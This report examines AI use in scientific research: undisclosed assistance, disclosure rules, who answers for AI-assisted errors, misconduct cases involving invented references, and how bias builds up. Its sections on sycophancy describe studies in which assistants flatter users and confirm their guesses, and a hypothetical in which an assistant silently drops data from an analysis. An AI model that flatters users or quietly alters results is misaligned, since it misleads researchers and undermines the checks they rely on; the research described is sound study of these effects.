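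Two other teams used commercial detectors, programs that score each text for signs of AI. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran one on 7,251 articles in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. Evanko and Di Natale, who both work for the American Association for Cancer Research, ran another on 46,500 abstracts submitted to its journals, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. The detector flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024. The association requires authors to disclose AI use, but Price (2025), quoting a report in *Nature*, writes in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* that fewer than 25% of authors did so.

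| Study | Texts | Texts with signs of AI for each one that declared it | Known source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers, 2025 | About 66 | Missed declarations in up to 2% of papers |
| He and Bu | Papers in leading journals, early 2025 | About 40 | Counted declarations in two sections only |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Medical articles, 2022 to March 2025 | About 33 | Detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles a month before ChatGPT, and only 6 of the 15 articles that declared AI |
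| Evanko and Di Natale; Price | Cancer research manuscripts, 2024 | More than 4 | Detector flagged 0.22% of abstracts written before ChatGPT |

Detector errors matter most for the medical articles. Wolfrath and colleagues' detector flagged 2.7% of all articles, but it had flagged nearly as large a share in some months before ChatGPT, when the articles were almost certainly human work. Some authors counted as not disclosing AI use may therefore have had nothing to declare. But the detector also missed most of the articles whose authors had declared AI use. In the cancer journals, false alarms could account for only about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024. None of the four methods can reliably distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one whose grammar it corrected, so the figures cover undisclosed AI help of any size.

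Authors declare AI use far more often when a venue asks about it prominently. Mohapatra and Pruthi found declarations in 64% of the 19,525 papers they examined from submissions to ICLR 2026, an AI conference that encouraged a separate section on AI use. The share was 40% at EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference that let authors declare AI use in the paper or in a checklist. Computer scientists may be more open about AI than doctors or astronomers, but the gap between these shares and 0.81% is too large for that to be the only reason.

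The declared share has also risen in every field with figures for several years. Saad and Ting counted 153 declarations in 2025 and 175 in the first half of 2026, so the rate more than doubled. Over the same period, their estimate of assisted papers rose from 54% to 87%. They write that the gap between use and declaration is not closing, but by these counts it has probably narrowed a little. If routine use makes authors less likely to declare AI, other influences have so far had a larger effect.

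### Whether declaring AI use costs trust

Authors may also leave their AI use undisclosed because disclosure can make others trust them less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested this effect in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell in each, according to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a report from their university. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers who used AI 20% less. Assurances that a person had reviewed the output, or that AI had only proofread it, did not prevent the loss. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use.

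Authors who are unlikely to be found out are safer not declaring their use of AI. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) make this argument about science as a whole in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*. They argue that voluntary rules cannot be enough, because a declaration disadvantages the author while benefiting everyone who relies on the literature. They cite a finding that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI assisted with it.

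In one experiment, by contrast, readers trusted AI-edited research abstracts more when they knew how the abstracts had been written. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge abstracts written by a human, written by a human and edited by a model, or written by a model alone. One group was told which kind they were reading, and the other had to guess. On a scale from −2 to +2, the informed group gave edited abstracts an average trust rating of 0.83, compared with 0.28 in the guessing group.

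This does not show that a declaration increases trust in ordinary reading, because the guessing group had to look for signs of AI, and most people who read a paper without a declaration are not thinking about AI. The informed group also trusted human-written abstracts more than the guessing group did, at 0.78 against 0.38. The ratings within the informed group are more useful. These readers trusted edited abstracts about as much as human-written ones and gave lower ratings, 0.54, to abstracts that a model had written alone, though with so few readers the difference may be chance. Admitting to language editing may do little to reduce trust among people who use language models themselves, as all 69 readers did.

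Fear of losing trust probably explains only part of why researchers don't disclose AI use. In the survey of eating-disorder researchers, 16% of those who had not disclosed it cited concern about how others would see it, while far more thought their use was too minor. Some people may be reluctant to admit this concern, but the larger problem seems to be that they think they have nothing to report.

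Leaving AI use undeclared is also becoming riskier. NeurIPS 2026, another AI conference, rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track because a detector had marked much of their text as AI-generated, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). The organisers also considered the authors' declarations. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that a declaration can protect an author whose work a detector wrongly flags.

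### What the rules ask for

Most leading journals now require authors to disclose AI use. In January 2025, 3,556 of the 5,114 journals in He and Bu's study did so, 27 banned AI use and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. Such rules usually also bar AI from being listed as an author and hold the human authors responsible for the work.

He and Bu found that AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy. This does not mean the policies failed, because most of them permit AI for writing. Disclosure is a better test. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers that declared AI use appeared in those journals. By this rough comparison, the policies did little to increase disclosure, though some may have been too recent to affect papers already in preparation.

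Vague rules may be one reason AI use goes unrecorded. Mohapatra and Pruthi examined the general policies of four large computing and engineering societies and found that none specified which details a declaration should contain. The robotics society of IEEE, an engineering association, is stricter. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) reports that the society requires authors to name the AI system, identify the sections that contain its output and explain how far they used it.

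Vague rules also encourage uninformative declarations. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical declaration in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions, and a detector classed it as AI-generated. Of the ICLR declarations, 96.5% mentioned editing the text. Yet the 109 computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought disclosing such editing was rarely necessary, and considered disclosure most important when AI generates synthetic data, develops theory or proposes hypotheses. Declarations of synthetic data were rare, at 2.1%, though few papers may have used any.

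The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), a set of recommendations for researchers, research organisations and funders, reached their third version in May. According to Humboldt University of Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*, the new version recommends that researchers be open about AI use when they work with third parties, and that they verify cited sources, factual claims and the content of summaries. The advice on third parties matters because most work at an institute like Fraunhofer reaches clients and partners without being published in a journal. It would still not cover the sociologist's internal report if the report was never shared outside the organisation.

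The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2 June 2026). According to the Lorentz Center, the Dutch institute whose workshop led to the declaration, it calls for clear disclosure of AI use, with mathematicians remaining responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work. Disclosure has a somewhat different purpose in mathematics because readers can check a proof without knowing who or what produced it. It helps them less in judging whether a result is right than in judging who deserves credit for it and whether anyone understands it.

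### The comparison with ordinary software

Scientists have never declared all the software they use. Few papers mention the spell-checker or the spreadsheet, and many name a statistics package without its version, so it is fair to ask why AI assistants should face a stricter rule. Some respondents to the *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026), run for the journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics*, want journals to treat AI tools like any other software, with authors citing them properly and making sure that others can reproduce the results. That is more than most authors now do for AI tools or other software.

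The objection to declaring AI use is strong for language editing. A model that corrects grammar does roughly what a copy-editor or spell-checker does, and declaring it tells readers little about whether the findings hold. If journals stopped asking for these declarations, readers would notice the remaining ones more easily. The objection is also strong when an assistant writes an analysis program that the authors test and publish, because readers can use the program to check the result, whoever wrote it.

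The comparison with statistics software fails when the result depends on the assistant's own judgement, as it did with the farmers' answers. A standard test for comparing two averages gives the same result in any statistics package, and a reader can check it from the formula. An assistant may sort the same 1,200 answers differently on each attempt, and no formula describes how it sorts them. In discussing training, Castellacci and colleagues similarly argue that a calculator automates a narrow procedure, while generative AI takes over reading, writing and analysis.

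Unrecorded use of ordinary software has also caused harm. Spreadsheet programs turned gene names such as SEPT2 into dates, and the errors spread into many published data files. Geneticists could trace the cause because the programs made the same mistake every time, on any computer. If an AI assistant misread a common phrase in farmers' survey answers and the vendor has since withdrawn that model, nobody can reproduce the mistake to find it.

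## Who answers for AI-assisted research

A complete record of what an assistant did would let a reader trace a wrong result to its source, but somebody would still have to answer for it. Most journals and institutes say this is the person named on the work. The rule is clear and mostly sensible, but that person may no longer have the knowledge or control that made them the right one to ask.

### Explaining, deciding and bearing the consequences

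Accountability for research involves being able to explain the work, deciding what goes into it, and bearing the consequences if it is wrong. When a biologist plans an experiment, analyses the data by hand and publishes alone, all three fall to her. She can tell a reviewer why she left out a sample, she made that choice herself, and a retraction would damage her career.

Gautam, Choi and colleagues define accountability for AI-assisted research as an obligation to explain and justify work to an identifiable forum that can correct or punish. For a paper, this forum is the journal or a misconduct board, and for a commissioned study it is the client. An internal report may have no forum other than the meeting where it is discussed.

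The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, which concerns who has to pay for harm. An institute can refund a client for a faulty study even if nobody there can explain how the fault arose. The client still wouldn't know which of the institute's other studies to distrust.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers since Aristotle have accepted two main excuses for doing wrong: the person did not know what they were doing, or they had no choice. Responsibility therefore requires knowledge and control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies a version of this principle to machines, in which a person is responsible only if they know the facts surrounding their action and can choose freely among alternatives.

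Routine use of an assistant can weaken an author's knowledge without anyone noticing. Authors who delegate an analysis know what they asked for and what came back, but they miss the steps in between that they would know from doing the work themselves. They may also be unable to check the result, because they have lost the skill or never had it. Gautam and colleagues found that the confident tone of AI output made it harder for researchers to see which parts needed the most scrutiny. A junior colleague who is unsure of a number will often hesitate, but an assistant may present a wrong number as fluently as a right one.

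Authors formally keep full control because they can reject any sentence, but exercising that control takes time. Suppose a department produces four reports a month and spends 20 hours checking them, or five hours each. If an AI assistant raises output to twelve reports and nobody adds checking time, each report gets an hour and forty minutes. The head of department still signs every report and can still stop any of them, but is less likely to find a problem that would justify doing so.

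Authors can also approve decisions that nobody consciously made, for example by accepting the statistical method an assistant proposes without considering another.

### A wrong figure in an institute report

Suppose an energy institute measures heating costs in 400 homes that have switched to heat pumps. In 300 of them, costs fell by an average of 30%. In the other 100, they rose by an average of 18%. The average saving across all 400 is therefore 18%.

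A junior researcher asks an assistant to analyse data on heat pumps and draft a summary. The assistant averages only the homes that saved money and writes that heat pumps cut costs by 30%. The project lead approves the report, and the press office shortens it with the same assistant. A city then plans its subsidies around that figure. Six months later, a consultant working for the city asks why so many residents have complained about their bills.

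| Who handled the figure | What they checked | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | Ten homes in the table against the original records, all correct | The project lead knows the field and would notice an implausible result |
| Project lead | The argument and the wording | The junior researcher had calculated the figure |
| Press office | That the press release matched the report | Scientists had checked everything in the report |

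The junior researcher did check the homes' records, and each one was right. The error was that the assistant had left out 100 homes. The project lead had no reason to find 30% odd, and the press office did its job properly. The assistant's omission was the decisive step, but the city cannot hold an assistant accountable.

When the city calls, the project lead has to answer for the figure but cannot explain it. The junior researcher might be able to reconstruct it if the code or the chat still exists. Nobody decided to leave out the 100 homes. The city bears the cost until it can recover some of it from the institute.

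### The problem of many hands

The difficulty of blaming anyone for a joint failure is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He argued for judging each person by what they had caused and how freely they had acted, rather than putting all the blame on whoever is at the top or spreading it over the whole organisation.

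Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, criticises the excuses that people in organisations use, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one person, it excuses everybody, and then nobody is responsible. The energy institute's staff have a similar excuse, that each thought someone else had checked, which fails for the same reason.

Thompson also argues that ignorance does not excuse negligence. Managers are at fault if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they could not have foreseen the particular one. The project lead could not have guessed that the assistant would drop 100 homes, but anyone who runs projects with AI assistants should know that these assistants make errors in analysis. By this standard, the project lead was at fault for sending out a headline figure that no person had recalculated.

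It helps to describe the failure precisely, as Thompson recommends. No one person caused the city's bad subsidy plan, but nobody recalculated the headline figure before the report went out. An institute can find out whether that was anyone's job and, if so, whose.

Thompson concedes that this method has a limit, because the harm can be much larger than all the individual faults put together. Three people each skipped perhaps half an hour's work, and as a result a city misspent its budget. He proposes making named people responsible for the design of the organisation, so that they have to look for weak points in its procedures and get them changed. These people should be independent enough to criticise and know the organisation well enough to see what is wrong, though he admits that these two requirements tend to conflict. At the institute, such a person would have to make sure there was a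 rule on recalculating headline figures, and would answer for it if there were none. Thompson notes that this solution also adds one more person to those who share responsibility.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias describes a harder problem, which would remain even if investigators traced every step. Ordinarily, the operator answers for the consequences if a machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. This arrangement fails for a machine that learns, because no manual can describe what it will do after it has learned. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the operator did nothing wrong. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or face what he calls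 a responsibility gap, where it would be unjust to blame anyone.

Unlike his lift, AI assistants don't usually keep learning as they work, but nobody can predict their output from a manual either, so this part of his argument applies to them. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the lift acts on its own, while an assistant's draft has no effect until somebody uses it. The project lead only had to read the draft and recalculate one number, not predict what the assistant would write.

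Matthias considers having a human expert check the machine and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a program that looks for lung cancer cells, because it was meant for remote areas with no pathologist. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. That claim is too strong for research, where institutes give assistants mainly to experts and checking can be much quicker than doing the work. But Matthias's case does resemble that of the Argonne safety specialist who could not program and had a language model write an application. It also resembles the agent that completes a day's analysis in an hour, because he counts supervision as impossible when a machine works too fast for people to follow or when supervising it costs too much.

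Research institutes mostly control whether there is a gap in accountability for AI-assisted work. They create one when they let staff publish work that nobody at the institute can check, or when they leave staff no time to check it.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, fears that the wrong person will be blamed, whereas Matthias feared that nobody could fairly be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation.

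One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged equipment that started the accident. Early headlines blamed human error, and people kept blaming the operators even after experts had described the wider faults.

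Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots reacted wrongly. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, even though software does most of the flying. Elish writes that control has been distributed while "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

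At the energy institute, the junior researcher is the easiest person to blame. If a newspaper reports the error, the institute can say that a young colleague used AI carelessly. The assistant, the licence and the tight schedule would then seem sound, and the people who chose them would not have to explain their choices.

The comparison is limited because the crew of Flight 447 had little more than four minutes, while the junior researcher had weeks and could have asked a colleague. The nearest operator is also not always blamed. Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because the story broke only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. An institute could similarly avoid blaming the wrong person by investigating before it names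 anyone.

### Is the signing author always fully responsible?

The usual reply to all three arguments is that they don't matter, because whoever signs the work chose to use the assistant and chose to sign, and so is fully responsible for it. Holding signers responsible gives readers a person to write to, rules out every excuse in advance, and gives authors a strong reason to check their work before they publish.

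Under the rule, the project lead who signed the energy report must accept the blame, correct the figure and apologise to the city. But the rule doesn't enable the project lead to explain the figure, and it doesn't change the institute's schedule, so the next report may fail in the same way.

The claim that nobody had to sign is also weaker in an organisation. If the institute has tripled its targets because everyone now has an assistant, the project lead cannot refuse to sign without missing them. The signature should still count, but the managers who set the targets then share the responsibility, as Thompson's approach would require.

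Statements of responsibility can also have few consequences for the people who make them. Thompson makes this complaint about officials who "take responsibility", and authors now routinely write similar sentences. *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026), a computer science paper, names four AI models used for writing assistance and states that its authors verified all AI-assisted content and take full responsibility. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) makes the same promise, but also lists which model helped with which section, including help with refining an algorithm and checking proofs, so readers know where to look if something seems wrong.

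A person named as a paper's author may never have seen it. Asaf (2026) reports in *“AI Slop” Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names* that little-known journals have published AI-written papers under the names of prominent professors who did not write them. A rule that relies on signatures therefore works only if somebody verifies them.

The signing rule is therefore a good default, but it settles only one of the three questions. It works best when the signer has checked the work. At worst, it lets an organisation buy assistants for everyone and leave the risk with whoever signs.

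### AI as an author

In early 2023, a few papers listed ChatGPT as an author. Publishers and editors quickly ruled this out. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, stated that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. It holds human authors responsible for everything in the manuscript, including the parts an AI tool produced.

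The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, also excludes chatbots as authors. It requires every author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped write or critically revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for the whole of it. A chatbot cannot meet the last requirement, whatever it contributed.

Editors thus exclude AI from authorship because it cannot take responsibility for a paper, even where it did much of the work. Under the medical editors' rules, if a scientist lets an agent plan a study, analyse the data and write the paper, and then merely approves it, the scientist has not contributed enough to be an author and the agent cannot be one. Strictly speaking, the paper then has no author and should not be published.

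### How misconduct rules treat AI errors

Under research-integrity rules, responsibility depends mostly on how careful a person was, whatever tool they used. Danish law defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally or through gross negligence. The United States uses similar categories for federally funded health research, requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and excludes honest error. Whether using a reference invented by an AI assistant counts as misconduct therefore depends on the researcher's intent and care, and blaming the AI is not automatically a defence. The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, revised in 2023, goes further by listing hiding AI use as an unacceptable practice.

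The standard for what counts as careless will shift as assistants change. As long as everybody knows that assistants invent references, an author who doesn't check them is clearly careless. If an assistant gets 999 references in 1,000 right, skipping the check becomes easier to defend, and a board may find nobody at fault for the one that is wrong. More reliable assistants could therefore reduce the number of errors but leave nobody accountable for a larger share of those that remain.

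### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Denmark's board on research misconduct decided its first case of AI misconduct in May 2025. According to B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026), a sports historian at the University of Copenhagen had used AI for a research article whose introduction contained ten passages with fictitious text and references. The board unanimously found that he had committed misconduct through at least gross negligence.

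The professor admitted the mistakes but denied that they were misconduct. He said he had never used AI in research before, and that the invented passages were too absurd to do harm. The second argument is unconvincing, because a reader who doesn't know the field may trust a reference without looking it up. Inexperience is a better excuse, though by Thompson's standard a professor should have known that a new tool might make mistakes. The board rejected his complaint because he had presented no new information.

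The professor explained what had happened, and the decision to use the text was clearly his. He retired shortly before the ruling, and the university would not say whether the ruling had led to any action against him, because it was a personnel matter. The public learned of the ruling more than a year later, after a newspaper obtained access to it.

Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) describes a Swedish case that ended differently. A professor of responsible AI faced allegations that her book contained references invented by AI. She denied that they were fabricated and spoke of "ordinary editing mistakes", and the national committee dismissed the case. The Danish board did not have to establish where the fictitious passages came from, because the professor in that case admitted it. When an author denies using AI, a board may have little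 evidence unless somebody kept a record of how the text was written.

Journal editors, who should catch such errors, can also make them. In May 2026, two editors of a higher education journal published an editorial in it with several fake references. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating. Fake references don't prove that anyone used AI, but they raise the same question of who checks editors' own work.

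An organisation as a whole usually answers for errors in its reports. In 2025, a University of Sydney academic found invented references and a made-up court quotation in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for the Australian government. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and repaid part of its fee. KPMG, another large firm, has since published a report on AI that was full of AI hallucinations, according to Hale (2026) in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*. A refund like Deloitte's is a clear consequence, and a misconduct board could hardly have imposed one. But the firm pays it, and clients may never learn who failed to check the report or whether the firm has changed its procedures.

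No junior employee publicly took the blame in any of these cases, so they don't support Elish's fear. They don't refute it either, because a newspaper would rarely hear about a doctoral student who lost a contract over an error in an internal report.

### When AI supplies the main ideas

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, for example all the houses in a town to a power line. Computer scientists had looked for decades for a method that always finds this tree in time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices, and the best earlier method came extremely close to that speed. On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song published such a method in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

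In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes researchers who wrote that AI had entirely generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

How much an AI contributed is a poor measure of whether anyone can answer for the result. AI contributed far more to this paper than to the Danish professor's introduction, yet this paper's authors are better able to answer for their work. They simplified the proof, which is hard to do without understanding it, so they should be able to explain each step. They decided what to publish, and their reputations would suffer if the proof failed. They also stated what they had not done, so readers won't mistakenly credit them with the ideas.

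AI-assisted research is easier to check in theoretical computer science than in most fields, because any expert can go through the proof. To find the error in the heat pump report, a reader would need the data, the code and a reason to suspect that 100 homes were missing. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a paper from the same month, describes a similar division of work. Its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussions with ChatGPT, then verified that everything was correct and original, including the references.

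Even in mathematics, people can know that a result is right without being able to explain it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with proofs that a computer program had checked. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had yet to understand more than a few of these proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems and found the solution bewildering. The computer-checked proofs are not in doubt, and an engineer could safely rely on them, but nobody at that point could have explained to a student why one of these theorems is true.

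## How bias can build up over time

An institute has no way to check its literature reviews for bias towards certain journals, or its funding decisions for bias towards certain topics, that compares to the way a program can check a formal proof. An AI assistant can introduce such a bias on its first day, because its training data contained more of some things than others. The CSIRO user who kept getting papers from the same few publishers probably ran into this kind of bias. An institute can look for it with one round of tests before buying any licences.

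Even a constant bias has more effect as use spreads. Suppose an assistant scores grant proposals written in fluent English 5 points too high on a 100-point scale. If assessors adopt its scores in a fifth of their reviews, fluent proposals gain 1 point on average. If they adopt its scores in four fifths, the average gain is 4 points, even though the model and the assessors' opinions haven't changed.

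Emerging bias can grow in four other ways. Users may adopt the assistant's errors as their own, or the assistant may confirm what they already believe. When many people rely on the same model, their mistakes may stop cancelling out. The vendor may also replace the model mid-project.

### Users who adopt the tool's errors

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a disease and asked people to diagnose it from pictures of tissue. For half the participants, a sample was diseased if it had more dark cells than light ones, and the rule was reversed for the other half. Some participants saw a label from a supposed AI above each picture. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants could see the right answer if they looked carefully.

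In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, participants who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples the AI had mislabelled, compared with 0.7 for those who worked without labels. In the second, with 199 people, the AI's labels were removed after 60 samples and everyone sorted another 25 alone. Participants who had worked with the labels kept making the same mistake as the AI.

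The participants had learned the rule only minutes earlier, so they had no experience to check the labels against. Senior scientists usually have that experience, but a doctoral student who learns to classify cells with software is in much the same position as the participants. The customer-support agents who kept some of their gains when their assistant failed had probably learned in a similar way. People who work with a tool can pick up both good and bad habits from it, and they may not know which are which.

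*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found the effect again in three new experiments with 616 people, and tested warnings as a remedy. Telling people the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors also helped, but people who had the AI and the warning still made more mistakes than people who had never had the AI.

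In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot studied how a small bias grows when it passes from people to an AI and back. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and they chose "sad" slightly too often. An AI trained on their answers had a stronger bias, and people who then worked with it moved towards its answers, often without noticing. The bias did not grow when participants saw other people's answers instead of the AI's. After seeing 100 of these answers, they chose "sad" for 54.8% of new groups of faces, about as often as the first participants had.

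Both teams used simple classifiers, which give an answer without a reason. A language model usually adds an explanation, which could make a wrong answer more convincing or easier to spot. The best evidence from real work is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, apparently because they had guessed its criteria. A case study cannot rule out other reasons for the change.

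### Assistants that agree with their users

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When members of an online forum had agreed that somebody was in the wrong, the models still sided with that person in 51% of cases. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who got a sycophantic reply about a personal conflict felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise than people who got a more critical one. They also trusted the sycophantic model more. The nearest equivalent in a research organisation would be a dispute over authorship.

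Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a task closer to research. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule from sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, and it gave them another set of numbers that obeyed the rule.

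When the chatbot gave random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When it ran on GPT-5.1 without instructions on which sets to choose, only 5.9% did, yet participants became more confident in their guesses. The rate was similar, at 8.4%, when the chatbot was instructed to give only sets that fitted the participant's guess. When it was instructed to contradict the guess, 14.1% found the rule, about half the rate with random sets.

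Even a perfectly rational person could be misled in this way. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 20, and somebody is undecided between "even numbers that go up by two", which allows 8 sets, and "any even numbers", which allows 1,000. The next set is 8-10-12. If the chatbot had picked it at random from the sets that obey the rule, it would be 125 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one (1/8 against 1/1,000), so the person should become almost certain of the narrow rule. But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 to match the person's guess, so it is not evidence for the guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many people, such exchanges do not change the chance of holding any particular hypothesis, but each person becomes surer of their own.

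Scientists usually get their data from an instrument or an archive rather than a chatbot. The risk of bias is greater when they ask an assistant for papers relevant to a hypothesis, or for a way to test it, and mention the answer they expect.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how to revise an estimate after new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some could then consult an assistant, while a control group decided alone. The assistant was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on decisions that had a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers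 asked to predict the result, 82% expected people to move further apart.

Users seem to have taken facts and counterarguments from the replies and discounted the flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the assistant even more sycophantic, people with opposite leanings converged less, but they did not end up further apart than people without an assistant.

These studies' results are less contradictory than they look, because Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI. Advice from a sycophantic assistant can be better than no advice but worse than advice from a frank one. The comparison with no AI matters more to an institute deciding whether to buy an assistant, and the comparison with a more critical AI matters more to one deciding how to configure it.

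Sycophantic AI did not make people steadily surer of themselves in a three-week study of 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Some participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest had no AI. Users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood as the weeks went on, but their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and they were about as intellectually humble as users of the neutral AI (d = 0.01).

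This is good evidence against a rapid build-up of overconfidence, at least about personal matters. However, the AI had no memory between conversations, so the study could not test one CSIRO participant's fear that an assistant would adapt to its users' preferences. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

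Sycophancy could also do harm by making researchers less likely to talk to colleagues. In a shorter experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel they had talked the problem through enough, and they expected that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. If scientists react the same way after discussing a hypothesis with an assistant, fewer colleagues will get the chance to object to it.

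### When many people use the same model

If people with opposite leanings consult the same assistant and their views move closer together, the group loses some of its diversity of opinion. That is good if they converge on the right answer, but a group benefits from differences when nobody knows the right answer.

Suppose twenty people assess a grant proposal independently. Some will rate it too high and others too low, and many of these errors cancel out. If all twenty first read the same assistant's summary, they may all miss the same weakness. Statisticians measure this loss as the effective number of independent assessors:

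effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

N is the number of assessors and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each assessor's error has variance v, the error in their average has variance v × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N, which is v divided by the effective number of assessors.

| Assessors | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
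|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the average correlation between assessors' errors, r, is 0.1, twenty assessors are equivalent to about 7 independent ones. If r is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 2. Adding more people helps little, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r. Assessors' errors are correlated even without AI, because assessors in the same field have read the same papers. It is unknown how much a shared assistant raises the correlation.

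A shared assistant may still be worth having if it makes each assessor more accurate. Suppose that unaided assessors are typically off by 10 points and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.1, and that an assistant cuts the typical error to 5 points but raises r to 0.5. The average of twenty assessors would be about as accurate as before, typically off by 3.6 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it. But the standard deviation of the assessors' scores would fall from about 9.5 points to 3.5, and the institute might take this closer agreement as a sign that the panel was right.

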